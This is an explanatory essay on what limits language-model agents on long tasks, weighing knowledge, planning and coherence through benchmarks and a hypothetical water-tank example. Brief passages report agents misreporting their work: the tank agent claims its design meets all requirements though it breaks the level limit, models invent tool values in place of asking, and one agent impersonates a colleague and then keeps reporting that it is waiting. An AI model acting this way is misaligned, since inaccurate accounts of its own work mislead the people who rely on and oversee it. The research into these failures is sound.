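# What limits language-model agents on long technical tasks: knowledge, planning or coherence

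## The three explanations and what counts as a long task

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. On its own, it reads a prompt and writes a reply. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a terminal command. A second program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next action. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and selects which parts of the growing record go back to the model. Some selection is unavoidable on long tasks because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting. It treats the harness separately because the same model finishes measurably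 longer tasks in a better harness.

Agents do many single technical steps well, but do much worse on jobs made up of hundreds of steps that depend on one another. Chen and colleagues call this difference the horizon gap. An early form of it appeared in GPT-5.2, an older model that, according to OpenAI, scored 77% on Olympiad-style science questions and 25% on research-style tasks. For current systems, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents in the company's own laboratories completed, on their own, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, published a harsher test of long jobs in eleven fields, including chip design, with an eight-hour limit for each job. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%,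 according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, although SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered some of the scores.

Figures like these do not yet show that length itself makes agents fail, because longer tasks are often also vaguer and their results harder to check. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring a training run,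 and on 25% of those that required writing code to serve models to users.

There are three competing explanations of the gap. The agent may lack domain knowledge, meaning facts, methods and tool use specific to a field or to one installation, whether learned in training or read in the task's documents. It may plan badly, where planning means choosing which steps to take and in what order, and revising those choices when results come in. Or it may lack coherence, the ability to carry a task through without making mistakes on steps it knows how to do or contradicting its goals, its constraints or the current state of the work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division, but its third term is "execution", which means carrying out the steps already set by the plan.

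### A water tank, and three ways to get it wrong

The following example is hypothetical. A tank two metres high loses water through an outlet at the bottom, and a motorised valve lets water in. An agent must build a mathematical model of the tank, choose a controller (a rule that sets the valve based on the measured level), tune it, test it under disturbances such as a partly blocked outlet, and write a report. It may use 200 trial runs. The agent is told at the start that the level must never pass 1.8 metres.

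Suppose first that the agent assumes the flow is proportional to the valve's opening. This tank has another common type of industrial valve, in which each equal increment of opening multiplies the flow by the same factor, so that half-open it passes perhaps a seventh of the full flow. A controller tuned on the wrong model will respond sluggishly when the valve is nearly shut and can make the level swing when it is nearly fully open. Trials around the usual level may never reveal the fault. This is a failure of knowledge, because the agent ordered its work sensibly and did every calculation correctly but lacked a fact that one line of a data sheet would have supplied.

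Suppose the agent now has the data sheet. It first uses 170 of its 200 runs to adjust the controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly the valve responds to an error in the level. It then opens the valve by a fixed amount and records how the level responds. This test is a way of identifying the plant, the engineering term for the system under control. The tank drains much faster than the agent had assumed, so the gains are useless, and 30 runs are too few to find new ones. The agent knew how to identify a plant and tune a controller, but it planned the two steps in the wrong order.

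In a third attempt, the valve model is right and the agent does identification before tuning. Its plan includes checking every candidate controller against the 1.8-metre limit. Some 250 commands later, it compares four controllers, picks the one with the smallest average error, and reports that the design meets all requirements. With the outlet partly blocked, that controller let the water rise to 1.87 metres. The agent had stopped applying the limit. Perhaps the harness had cut the opening instructions from the record to make room, or perhaps they were still there and had no effect on the choice. Confident reports like this are familiar from practice. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, drawing on OpenAI's figures, notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable work to correct.

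A typing error can also be a coherence failure. Suppose tuning gives a gain of 0.05 and the agent types 0.5 into the final file. As with the dropped limit, the agent had the right information and had made the right decision, then acted against both. Neither a manual nor a better plan would have helped, so execution counts here as part of coherence. The two failures still need different measurements, because an observer can count mistyped numbers step by step, whereas after a dropped limit each command may look fine by itself. Chen and colleagues define coherence more narrowly, as the consistency of an agent's actions with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. That definition covers the dropped limit well but fits the typing error awkwardly.

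*ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for control design, gives agents work of this kind. The agent uses shell commands and file edits, and writes a controller as code after a few hundred trial episodes on a simulated plant. A separate grader then runs the controller from starting conditions that the agent never had, on the original plant and on altered versions of it. The agent's reward is a single number, computed once at the end, so an overflowing tank would lower the reward by the same amount whether the cause was the valve, the order of work or the forgotten limit.

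### Steps, hours, tokens and days

The length of the tank task can be measured in several ways, and one measure can change without the others. The agent might issue 300 commands and finish in forty minutes. The trial logs might fill several hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read. A contractor new to the plant might need a working day for the same job, while an engineer who has run the tank for years might need two hours.

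The number of steps is a property of the task, but a step has no natural size. Sinha and colleagues define a step as one look-up and one addition, and a turn (one exchange with the model) may contain many steps. On some of *ControlHarbor*'s plants, a step is 8 to 15 milliseconds of simulated time, so a single command from the agent can set off many plant steps. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete at a stated success rate, so it can be used to compare models only on the same kind of step.

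Measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human avoids this difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the most widely used measure, the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation computes it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

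A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

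In METR's measure, the steps of a long task depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The length of a task in hours depends on who is timed. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, and someone who knows the system would often be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam, a critic of forecasts built on METR's chart, compares its 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview with real work inside AI companies. He finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own upward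 adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The tasks differ as well as the people timed, so exaggeration in the benchmark cannot explain the whole gap.

The amount of text an agent reads is also separate from the length of the task. METR does not regard searching ten million words for one sentence as a long task, because the search splits into independent pieces. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can run a task of very many steps in a small context window if it keeps summarising, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters later. More text can still lower performance on the same task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites work on web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a longer record of earlier interaction, even though the relevant information was still within the window.

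Finally, running time measures use more than difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every working day of its human researchers. That figure is a total for all the agents in a research organisation, not the length of any one agent's run. It does not measure output either, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that the company has not shown that it produced 3.1 times as much science. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon may run for far less than eight hours.

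### The case for each explanation

People who stress knowledge can argue that longer tasks are harder because each further step may require another fact or method. A model that lacks one in a hundred of them will then finish most short tasks but few long ones, even if it never plans badly or slips. Some of the facts that matter appear in no training text, such as which of the tank's two sensors reads high. METR's tests deliberately leave out most facts of this kind. They are self-contained, whereas METR says most real work draws on tacit knowledge and familiarity with the system at hand. People who stress knowledge can also argue that a general inability to stay coherent should show up in every field, yet time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. METR's best-known example of such a gap is poor support for this argument, however. Horizons for operating a computer by sight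 were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, and METR attributes the gap to such things as weak perception, which more knowledge would not fix.

The case for planning as the limit begins with agents that know the rules but still go wrong early. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning itself causes these errors, because it favours whatever looks best at the moment.

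In test environments with fixed rules and no randomness, agents that chose this way made short-sighted moves near the start and rarely recovered from them. Keeping several candidate sequences while still scoring them one step at a time did not fix this. Agents that looked ahead and judged whole sequences stayed on a correct path much longer and recovered from errors at any stage. On this view, the tank agent that tunes first fails because of that first decision, even if it does every later step correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) adds evidence from more than 3,100 recorded runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer, though the memory failures support the coherence explanation.

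METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) made an early case for coherence, arguing that agents often seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skill or knowledge for any single one. Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model with perfect knowledge and a perfect plan would still make mistakes over a long run. To test this, they gave models the knowledge, as a dictionary pairing words with numbers, and the plan, as the word to look up each turn. The models only had to keep a running total. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of having every total correct by turn 15. Small errors accumulate, so high accuracy on a single step doesn't make a model reliable over a long task.

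Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse of models on lengthened puzzles as a sign that the models' reasoning was an illusion. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before failing. They concede that keeping a running total is very different from real agent work, where many actions are possible at each step, and that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs. A real job may also allow several correct plans, so an agent that departs from the one it was given has not necessarily made a mistake.

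## How researchers tell the causes of failure apart

Researchers find out why agents fail on long tasks by labelling failed runs or by intervening. To label a run, they read its record and decide what caused the failure. To intervene, they change one thing about the agent's situation, run the task again and measure how much the success rate changes. In the water tank example, labelling would mean reading some 300 commands and deciding whether the valve, the order of work or the forgotten limit had spoiled the design. Intervening would mean giving the agent the valve's data sheet, repeating the task many times and counting how many more designs pass. Labelling takes fewer resources because it uses existing records. But every label involves guessing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, whereas researchers who intervene can measure it.

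### Labelling failed runs by cause

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduced the HORIZON benchmark in April 2026. HORIZON labels failures and also controls the length of its tasks. It measures length by intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent would need to complete the task. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, from the first search to the checkout. Counting the actions an agent actually takes would overstate the length of a simple task if the agent took 50 actions because it kept failing at one sub-task.

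The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one job. The intrinsic horizon of the joined job is the sum of the tasks' horizons plus some overhead, because the agent must switch between goals and check that work on one has not disturbed another. The extension level, *s*, is the number of sub-tasks in a job.

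GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then attempted more than 700 tasks on websites, an operating system's command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Of the 3,132 runs, 36.3% succeeded. In every domain, success dropped sharply once *s* passed a threshold, which was very low for web tasks and higher for databases and the command line. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Two independent jobs with a 93% chance each would both succeed 86% of the time. If the second-shortest tasks each combined two such jobs, the fall to 41% means that combining them itself lowered the success rate.

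To explain the failures, the researchers sorted them into seven categories within two broader groups. They borrowed these groups from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product or process can go wrong.

| Category | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change or misbehave, or the agent misses the change | Process |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it | Process |
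| Planning error | Wrong or badly ordered sub-steps, or a wrong single action | Process |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake stays in the record and distorts later steps | Process |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs has dropped out of the text it reads | Design |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an earlier constraint, often one still in its context window | Design |
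| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | Design |

Process-level failures, which arise during a run, made up 72.5% of the total, and the other 27.5% were design-level failures, which the researchers trace to how the agent is built. They found that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, so they doubt that larger models alone will be enough.

### How far the labels can be trusted

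A language model acting as a judge assigned the labels, and the researchers checked it on a small sample. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and the researchers also compared the judge with one person on 40 runs. They report the results as kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people sort runs into two equally common categories, they would agree on half the runs by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

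HORIZON's two experts reached a kappa of 0.61. Chance agreement among the seven categories might be about 0.35, since one category covers more than half of the runs. In that case, the experts disagreed on roughly ten of the 40 runs. The judge reached 0.84 with one person, so it agreed with that person better than the experts agreed with each other. The judge therefore labels consistently, but its labels can't show which expert was right. Forty runs are also too few to test the judge on rare categories.

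Planning errors are the largest category in HORIZON and also the broadest. They include a bad order of steps, but also syntax errors, wrong command options and wrong parameter formats, even where the overall plan is sound. The category would cover both the tank agent that typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 and an agent that had never learned the right format, so it mixes failures of knowledge, planning and coherence. In the robot domain, planning errors made up 94.9% of failures, but there the agent wrote out its whole sequence of movements in advance and the simulator carried it out. Hardly any other label could apply, because the agent had no later steps to get wrong.

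Choosing a label can be hard even with the full record of a run. In one of HORIZON's example runs, a web agent needed the total of a cancelled order. At step 32 it read the correct figure, $365.42, wrote that it would report it after opening the video-games page, and then wandered until it reached the 60-step limit. The researchers labelled this failure history error accumulation because the agent had been leaving the orders page too early from the start, but planning error or catastrophic forgetting would also fit. They acknowledge that one run can have several causes, but they give each run a single label, so their published shares add up to 100%.

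The finding about planning matches the counts, with 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's in that category. The counts support the finding about memory much less. Memory limitation accounts for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, which came far more often from the environment (32.5%) and from instructions (16.5%). All three design-level categories together account for 20.8% of the GPT model's failures and 6.6% of Claude's. Subtracting memory limitation leaves at most 2.5% for catastrophic forgetting in the GPT model and 4.4% in Claude, so it is not a dominant cause in either. Pooled over all failed runs, the same figures give a design-level share of about 15%, not the 27.5% in the headline split.

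HORIZON reports the shares by domain and by model rather than by *s*, so it also cannot show that the mix of causes shifts with length. It was unlikely to find many failures of knowledge, because for the web and operating-system domains the researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect baseline. This was a sensible way to make sure later failures came from length, but it excluded most tasks that needed a fact the model lacked. Both models date from 2025, so the shares may not hold for current ones.

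Pooling many labelling schemes does not remove these problems. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, three Oxford researchers merged more than sixty error categories from 27 papers, dated 2023 to 2026, into six clusters: faulty tool calls, planning and constraint failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety failures and faulty measurement. They find it somewhat reassuring that separate teams arrived at similar categories. But teams that use similar categories can still misclassify individual runs, and the researchers did not reproduce any of the underlying experiments.

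Its planning cluster has the same problem as HORIZON's. The cluster includes TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a valid final plan 0.6% of the time. TravelPlanner's error analysis found that agents lost sight of the whole task while working on a part, failed to call the right tool at the right step, and lost track of which constraints they had met. Two of these three errors are at least as much failures of coherence as of planning. "Decline over long tasks" describes when agents fail but doesn't identify the cause.

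The synthesis makes a stronger case that agents can handle the parts of a task and still fail the whole, since they met single constraints far more often than all of them together. That result is predicted whether the limit is knowledge, planning or coherence. The synthesis also reports that one re-analysis of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, cut an agent's success rate from about 12.5% to about 4% after correcting for leaked solutions and weak tests. Anyone who labels failures using the uncorrected results will miss many of them, because the test counted them as successes.

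### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The cause a labeller assigns to a failure also depends on which moment of the run they blame. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A labeller who blames the renaming will call this bad planning, one who blames the misdirected message will call it a slip, and one who blames the 81 turns will say that the agent lost track of the state of its work.

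In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed attributing a failed run to its earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Nobody made the corrections to test this. Instead, three experts spent about 84 hours reading 184 failed runs and judging what a correction would have done. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

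Some of that doubt comes from the rule itself. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that annotators have no known-correct action to replace the mistake with and cannot continue the task from the corrected step. Failures also often come from several errors that compound. Zhang and colleagues' rule assumes that the agent acts correctly after the repaired step, so fixing the first of two unrelated mistakes counts as fixing both.

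Language models have been poor at applying the rule. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. More recently, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30-step runs, each with one planted error. The models found the error in 56% to 59% of the runs. The two tests differ too much for the higher scores to measure progress.

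Early mistakes are the hardest to find, at least in some systems. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested judges on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs four specialists. The judges located the decisive error 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the sequence, 19% when it fell in the middle third and 52% when it fell in the last. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, in its initial planning and its choice of specialist. Late errors tend to leave visible signs, such as a web page that contradicts the answer, but a bad early plan can look reasonable until its results arrive. Such judges will probably miss many planning mistakes and blame whatever went wrong later.

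When researchers plant errors in an agent's runs, they know the labels are correct. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this, so any alarm a judge raises on an untouched run is a false alarm. However, planted errors may be easy to detect from their wording. Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that weighs the words of one step at a time and cannot compare steps. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of the set on which the language models had managed 56% to 59%. On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the planted ones, by 65.7% to 48.1%, but lost on the natural ones, by 20.0% to 54.5%. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can diagnose real failures.

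Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Zhang and colleagues' collection. In 37 of those 88, the model traced the failure to an earlier step than the one the human experts had called decisive. Both could be right, because the first mistake is not necessarily the one whose correction would have saved the run. The model's annotations are also no more authoritative than any other judge's. Wang and colleagues then ran a text search, which needed no judgement, and found a cause that the experts' labels had missed. In 26 of the collection's 58 runs of Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the human experts blamed a different agent. The agents may have made mistakes before the crash, but more knowledge, better planning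 or greater coherence would not have fixed the harness.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

One intervention is a supply test, in which researchers give the agent something it may lack, such as a manual or a finished plan, and measure how much its success rate rises. They can also edit the history by writing correct or incorrect earlier steps into the record the model reads. Sinha and colleagues did this to see whether past errors lead to new ones. Researchers can also take something away, such as a calculator or a notebook, and measure how much the success rate falls.

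Xu and Gao edited agents' runs to test what language-model judges relied on, which the judges' answers alone could not have revealed. When they removed the agents' written reasoning, the three judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points. In the original runs, the reasoning happened to stop at the planted error, so judges could have found the error from the stopping point alone. But when Xu and Gao added reasoning after that point, accuracy fell by at most 9 points for the models they tested. The judges had relied far more on the content of the reasoning than on where it stopped.

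The result of an intervention on an agent depends on what else the agent lacks. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task only if it has the knowledge it needs, plans well and stays coherent. It has the knowledge in 80% of runs, plans well in 50% and stays coherent in 50%, and the three are independent. It then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%, of runs. Perfectly fixing any one of the three raises its factor to 1.

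| Repaired | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.25 |
| Planning | 0.40 |
| Coherence | 0.40 |
| Knowledge and planning | 0.50 |
| Knowledge and coherence | 0.50 |
| Planning and coherence | 0.80 |
| All three | 1.00 |

Supplying only a manual raises an agent's success rate by 5 points, so a researcher may decide that knowledge hardly matters. The same manual adds 20 points, from 0.80 to 1.00, when the agent already plans well and stays coherent, because knowledge is then the only remaining limit. Repairing planning adds 20 points on its own and 40 once coherence is in place. It therefore makes little sense to name a single limit on an agent without saying which abilities it already has. The gains are more consistent when measured as ratios, because in this example repairing knowledge always multiplies the success rate by 1.25 and repairing planning always doubles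 it.

The same arithmetic shows why labellers can disagree even when they all read the runs correctly. Out of 100 runs, 80 fail, of which 45 lack exactly one ingredient and 35 lack at least two. Suppose that missing knowledge shows up first in a run, then bad planning, then lost coherence. A labeller who records the earliest cause will attribute 20 failures to knowledge, 40 to planning and 20 to coherence. One who records the latest cause will attribute 5 to knowledge, 25 to planning and 50 to coherence. Coherence therefore accounts for 25% of the failures under the first rule and about 63% under the second.

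### When the ingredients depend on one another

In practice, the ingredients are not independent. Knowledge can improve planning, as when the tank agent learns from a data sheet that it should measure the tank before tuning anything. If the manual also raises the chance of good planning from 0.5 to 0.7, success rises to 0.35 instead of 0.25, and part of what looked like a planning problem was a missing fact. A supplied plan can also contain knowledge. The step "fit a curved model of the valve before tuning" tells the agent that the valve needs a curved model, so higher success with the plan does not show that the agent was bad at planning.

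Supplying an ingredient can also make an agent less successful. Suppose a 200-page manual gives the agent every fact it needs but crowds its context window, lowering coherence from 0.5 to 0.35. Success then falls to 0.175, below where it started. Plans can have a similar effect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 runs by Liu and colleagues, who found that a poorly specified plan was worse than no plan.

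The most misleading case is when weaknesses cluster on the same tasks. Suppose the agent has all three ingredients on the easier half of its tasks. On the harder half, it has the knowledge 60% of the time but never plans well or stays coherent. The averages are still 0.8 for knowledge and 0.5 each for planning and coherence, but the success rate is now 0.50. Repairing only planning or only coherence gains nothing, because the other still fails on every hard task. Separate supply tests for planning and coherence would therefore miss both causes, even though repairing the two together raises success to 0.80.

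Researchers can address this by testing the ingredients in every combination, which for three ingredients means all eight rows of the table above. Each supplied text also needs a control, such as an irrelevant document of the same length, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. These comparisons can take many runs, and on long tasks a single run can last hours. At the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 0.20 from one of 0.40 takes about 80 runs in each condition, and distinguishing 0.20 from 0.25 takes about 1,100.

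## Domain knowledge: methods, tools and facts about the case at hand

One line of a data sheet would have prevented the tank agent's misunderstanding of its valve, but other gaps are harder to fill. Domain knowledge can be divided into four kinds. Textbook knowledge covers the general facts and methods of a field, such as how to tune a controller. Tool knowledge is knowing how to use a specialised program, including its commands, file formats and units. Local facts apply to only one codebase or installation, such as which of the tank's two sensors reads high. Tacit judgement is a sense of what is worth doing and when a result is good enough. Experts often have this sense but struggle to write it down.

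*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates knowledge a model absorbs in training from knowledge it obtains while working, for example by reading documents or observing results. Training can supply most textbook knowledge and covers popular tools, but not a program that few people write about or an interface that changed last month. Local facts are available mainly on site, and a company that trained a model on its own records would have to repeat the training whenever those facts changed, for example when somebody replaced a valve. Training can probably supply some judgement through examples and feedback, but part of it depends on what a particular employer or research group values.

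Agents often don't notice that they lack a local fact. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a test in which users left out information that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. An agent that doesn't know the sensor is faulty may likewise assume its readings are correct and never mention the assumption.

### What expert instructions add

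*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from written procedures. It paired each of 87 tasks in eight fields with one or more skill packages. A skill package is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, often with scripts and reference files, that the agent can open as it works. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour, and 28 would take more than four hours. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the packages and three times without.

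The packages raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain also varied by field:

| Field | Without packages | With packages | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 |
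| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues think the packages helped most where training data cover the necessary procedures poorly. That fits the knowledge explanation, although several fields have fewer than ten tasks. In one task, agents had to identify the measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without a package, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs succeeded. With a package that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and gave the function calls to fit it, 68.5% of runs succeeded.

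But a good package contains more than knowledge. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that many SkillsBench packages are close to solutions. For one flood task, the packages together supplied the interface to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the flooded days. Li and colleagues had screened the packages for leaked answers, such as expected outputs and task-specific constants. But a package that passes that screen can still give the agent a complete step-by-step plan, or a script that carries out several steps and leaves the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore reflects both knowledge and help with planning and execution.

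Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which packages made no measurable difference, which probably also inflated the gain. They acknowledge that they did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Even if the whole gain came from knowledge, the packages would have prevented only about a quarter of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may be due to knowledge that the packages omit, but longer documentation did little to help, as the five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average. Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because agents followed the package instead of using a simpler method that worked.

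### Instructions that agents find or write themselves

At work, nobody hands an agent exactly the right folder for each job. Liu, Ji and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has to find its own instructions. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of about 34,000 packages from public code repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with each move towards realistic conditions:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
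|---|---|
| Expert packages and an order to read them all | 55.4% |
| Expert packages, with reading left to the agent | 51.2% |
| Expert packages mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| The library to search, including the expert packages | 40.1% |
| The library to search, without the expert packages | 38.4% |
| No packages | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared even though the library still contained the expert packages. When the agent could choose which packages to open, it opened all the expert ones in only 49% of runs. Once the expert packages were removed, two weaker models did slightly worse with the library than with no packages, but the difference was no more than two points and could be chance. Search still helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, where finding packages and rewriting them for the task raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

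Instructions that models wrote for themselves did not help on SkillsBench. Li and colleagues had an agent study each task and write packages of instructions without solving it, then gave only those packages to a fresh agent. In all three combinations they tested, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no package. Expert packages raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations.

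An agent that lacks a fact cannot write it down, but this was not the only reason for the failure. When Li and colleagues read 12 runs from two of the combinations, they found that the agent had never opened the packages in 10 of them. In another run, writing the package used up the effort needed for the task itself. Some packages also contained confident mistakes. One told the agent to treat a 3D scan's coordinates as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading, so even this case is less clear than it looks.)

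The size of the loss depends on the edition of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing editions directly, because the list of tasks and the content of some tasks have changed. Self-written packages produced no average gain in either edition.

Giving agents local facts has produced weaker results than giving them expert procedures. Many software projects keep a file of notes for coding agents, with facts about the project and rules for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such files did not significantly raise success, although agents followed them and tested their work more thoroughly. The notes may still save effort, as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which they reduced the time or text that agents needed.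 One likely reason for the small effect on success is that an agent can find most facts about a codebase by reading the code. In a plant, however, an agent cannot look up the fact that a sensor reads high if no document records it.

### When the missing knowledge may be judgement

Agents can have the textbook and tool knowledge for a job and still produce poor work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the character of the data given to a tabular model has changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and web access. An author of each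 original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from them.

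The agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could exist, which the expert reviewer called "a huge leap".

Poor judgement is a plausible cause, because the agents had most of the criticism they needed. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they treated the paper's fatal flaws as no more important than minor ones.

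The same behaviour also counts as bad planning, because neither agent abandoned its overall approach, although both could have started again with a fresh subagent (a second agent that the first one directs). The agents also failed at coherence, breaking rules about exploration time and paper length that they had acknowledged. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the root cause, and their candidates included a lack of creativity, attachment to early ideas and short-sightedness.

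In pilot runs the agents explored too little, so the researchers set a 48-hour minimum before writing could begin, which a subagent could waive if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed too early. The rule evidently did not replace a good researcher's judgement. A sharper experiment would give the agent an expert's ranking of the flaws and let it decide how to respond. If it then redesigned its experiments, that would mean it had lacked judgement, whereas if it only added more caveats, that would mean it had trouble revising the plan.

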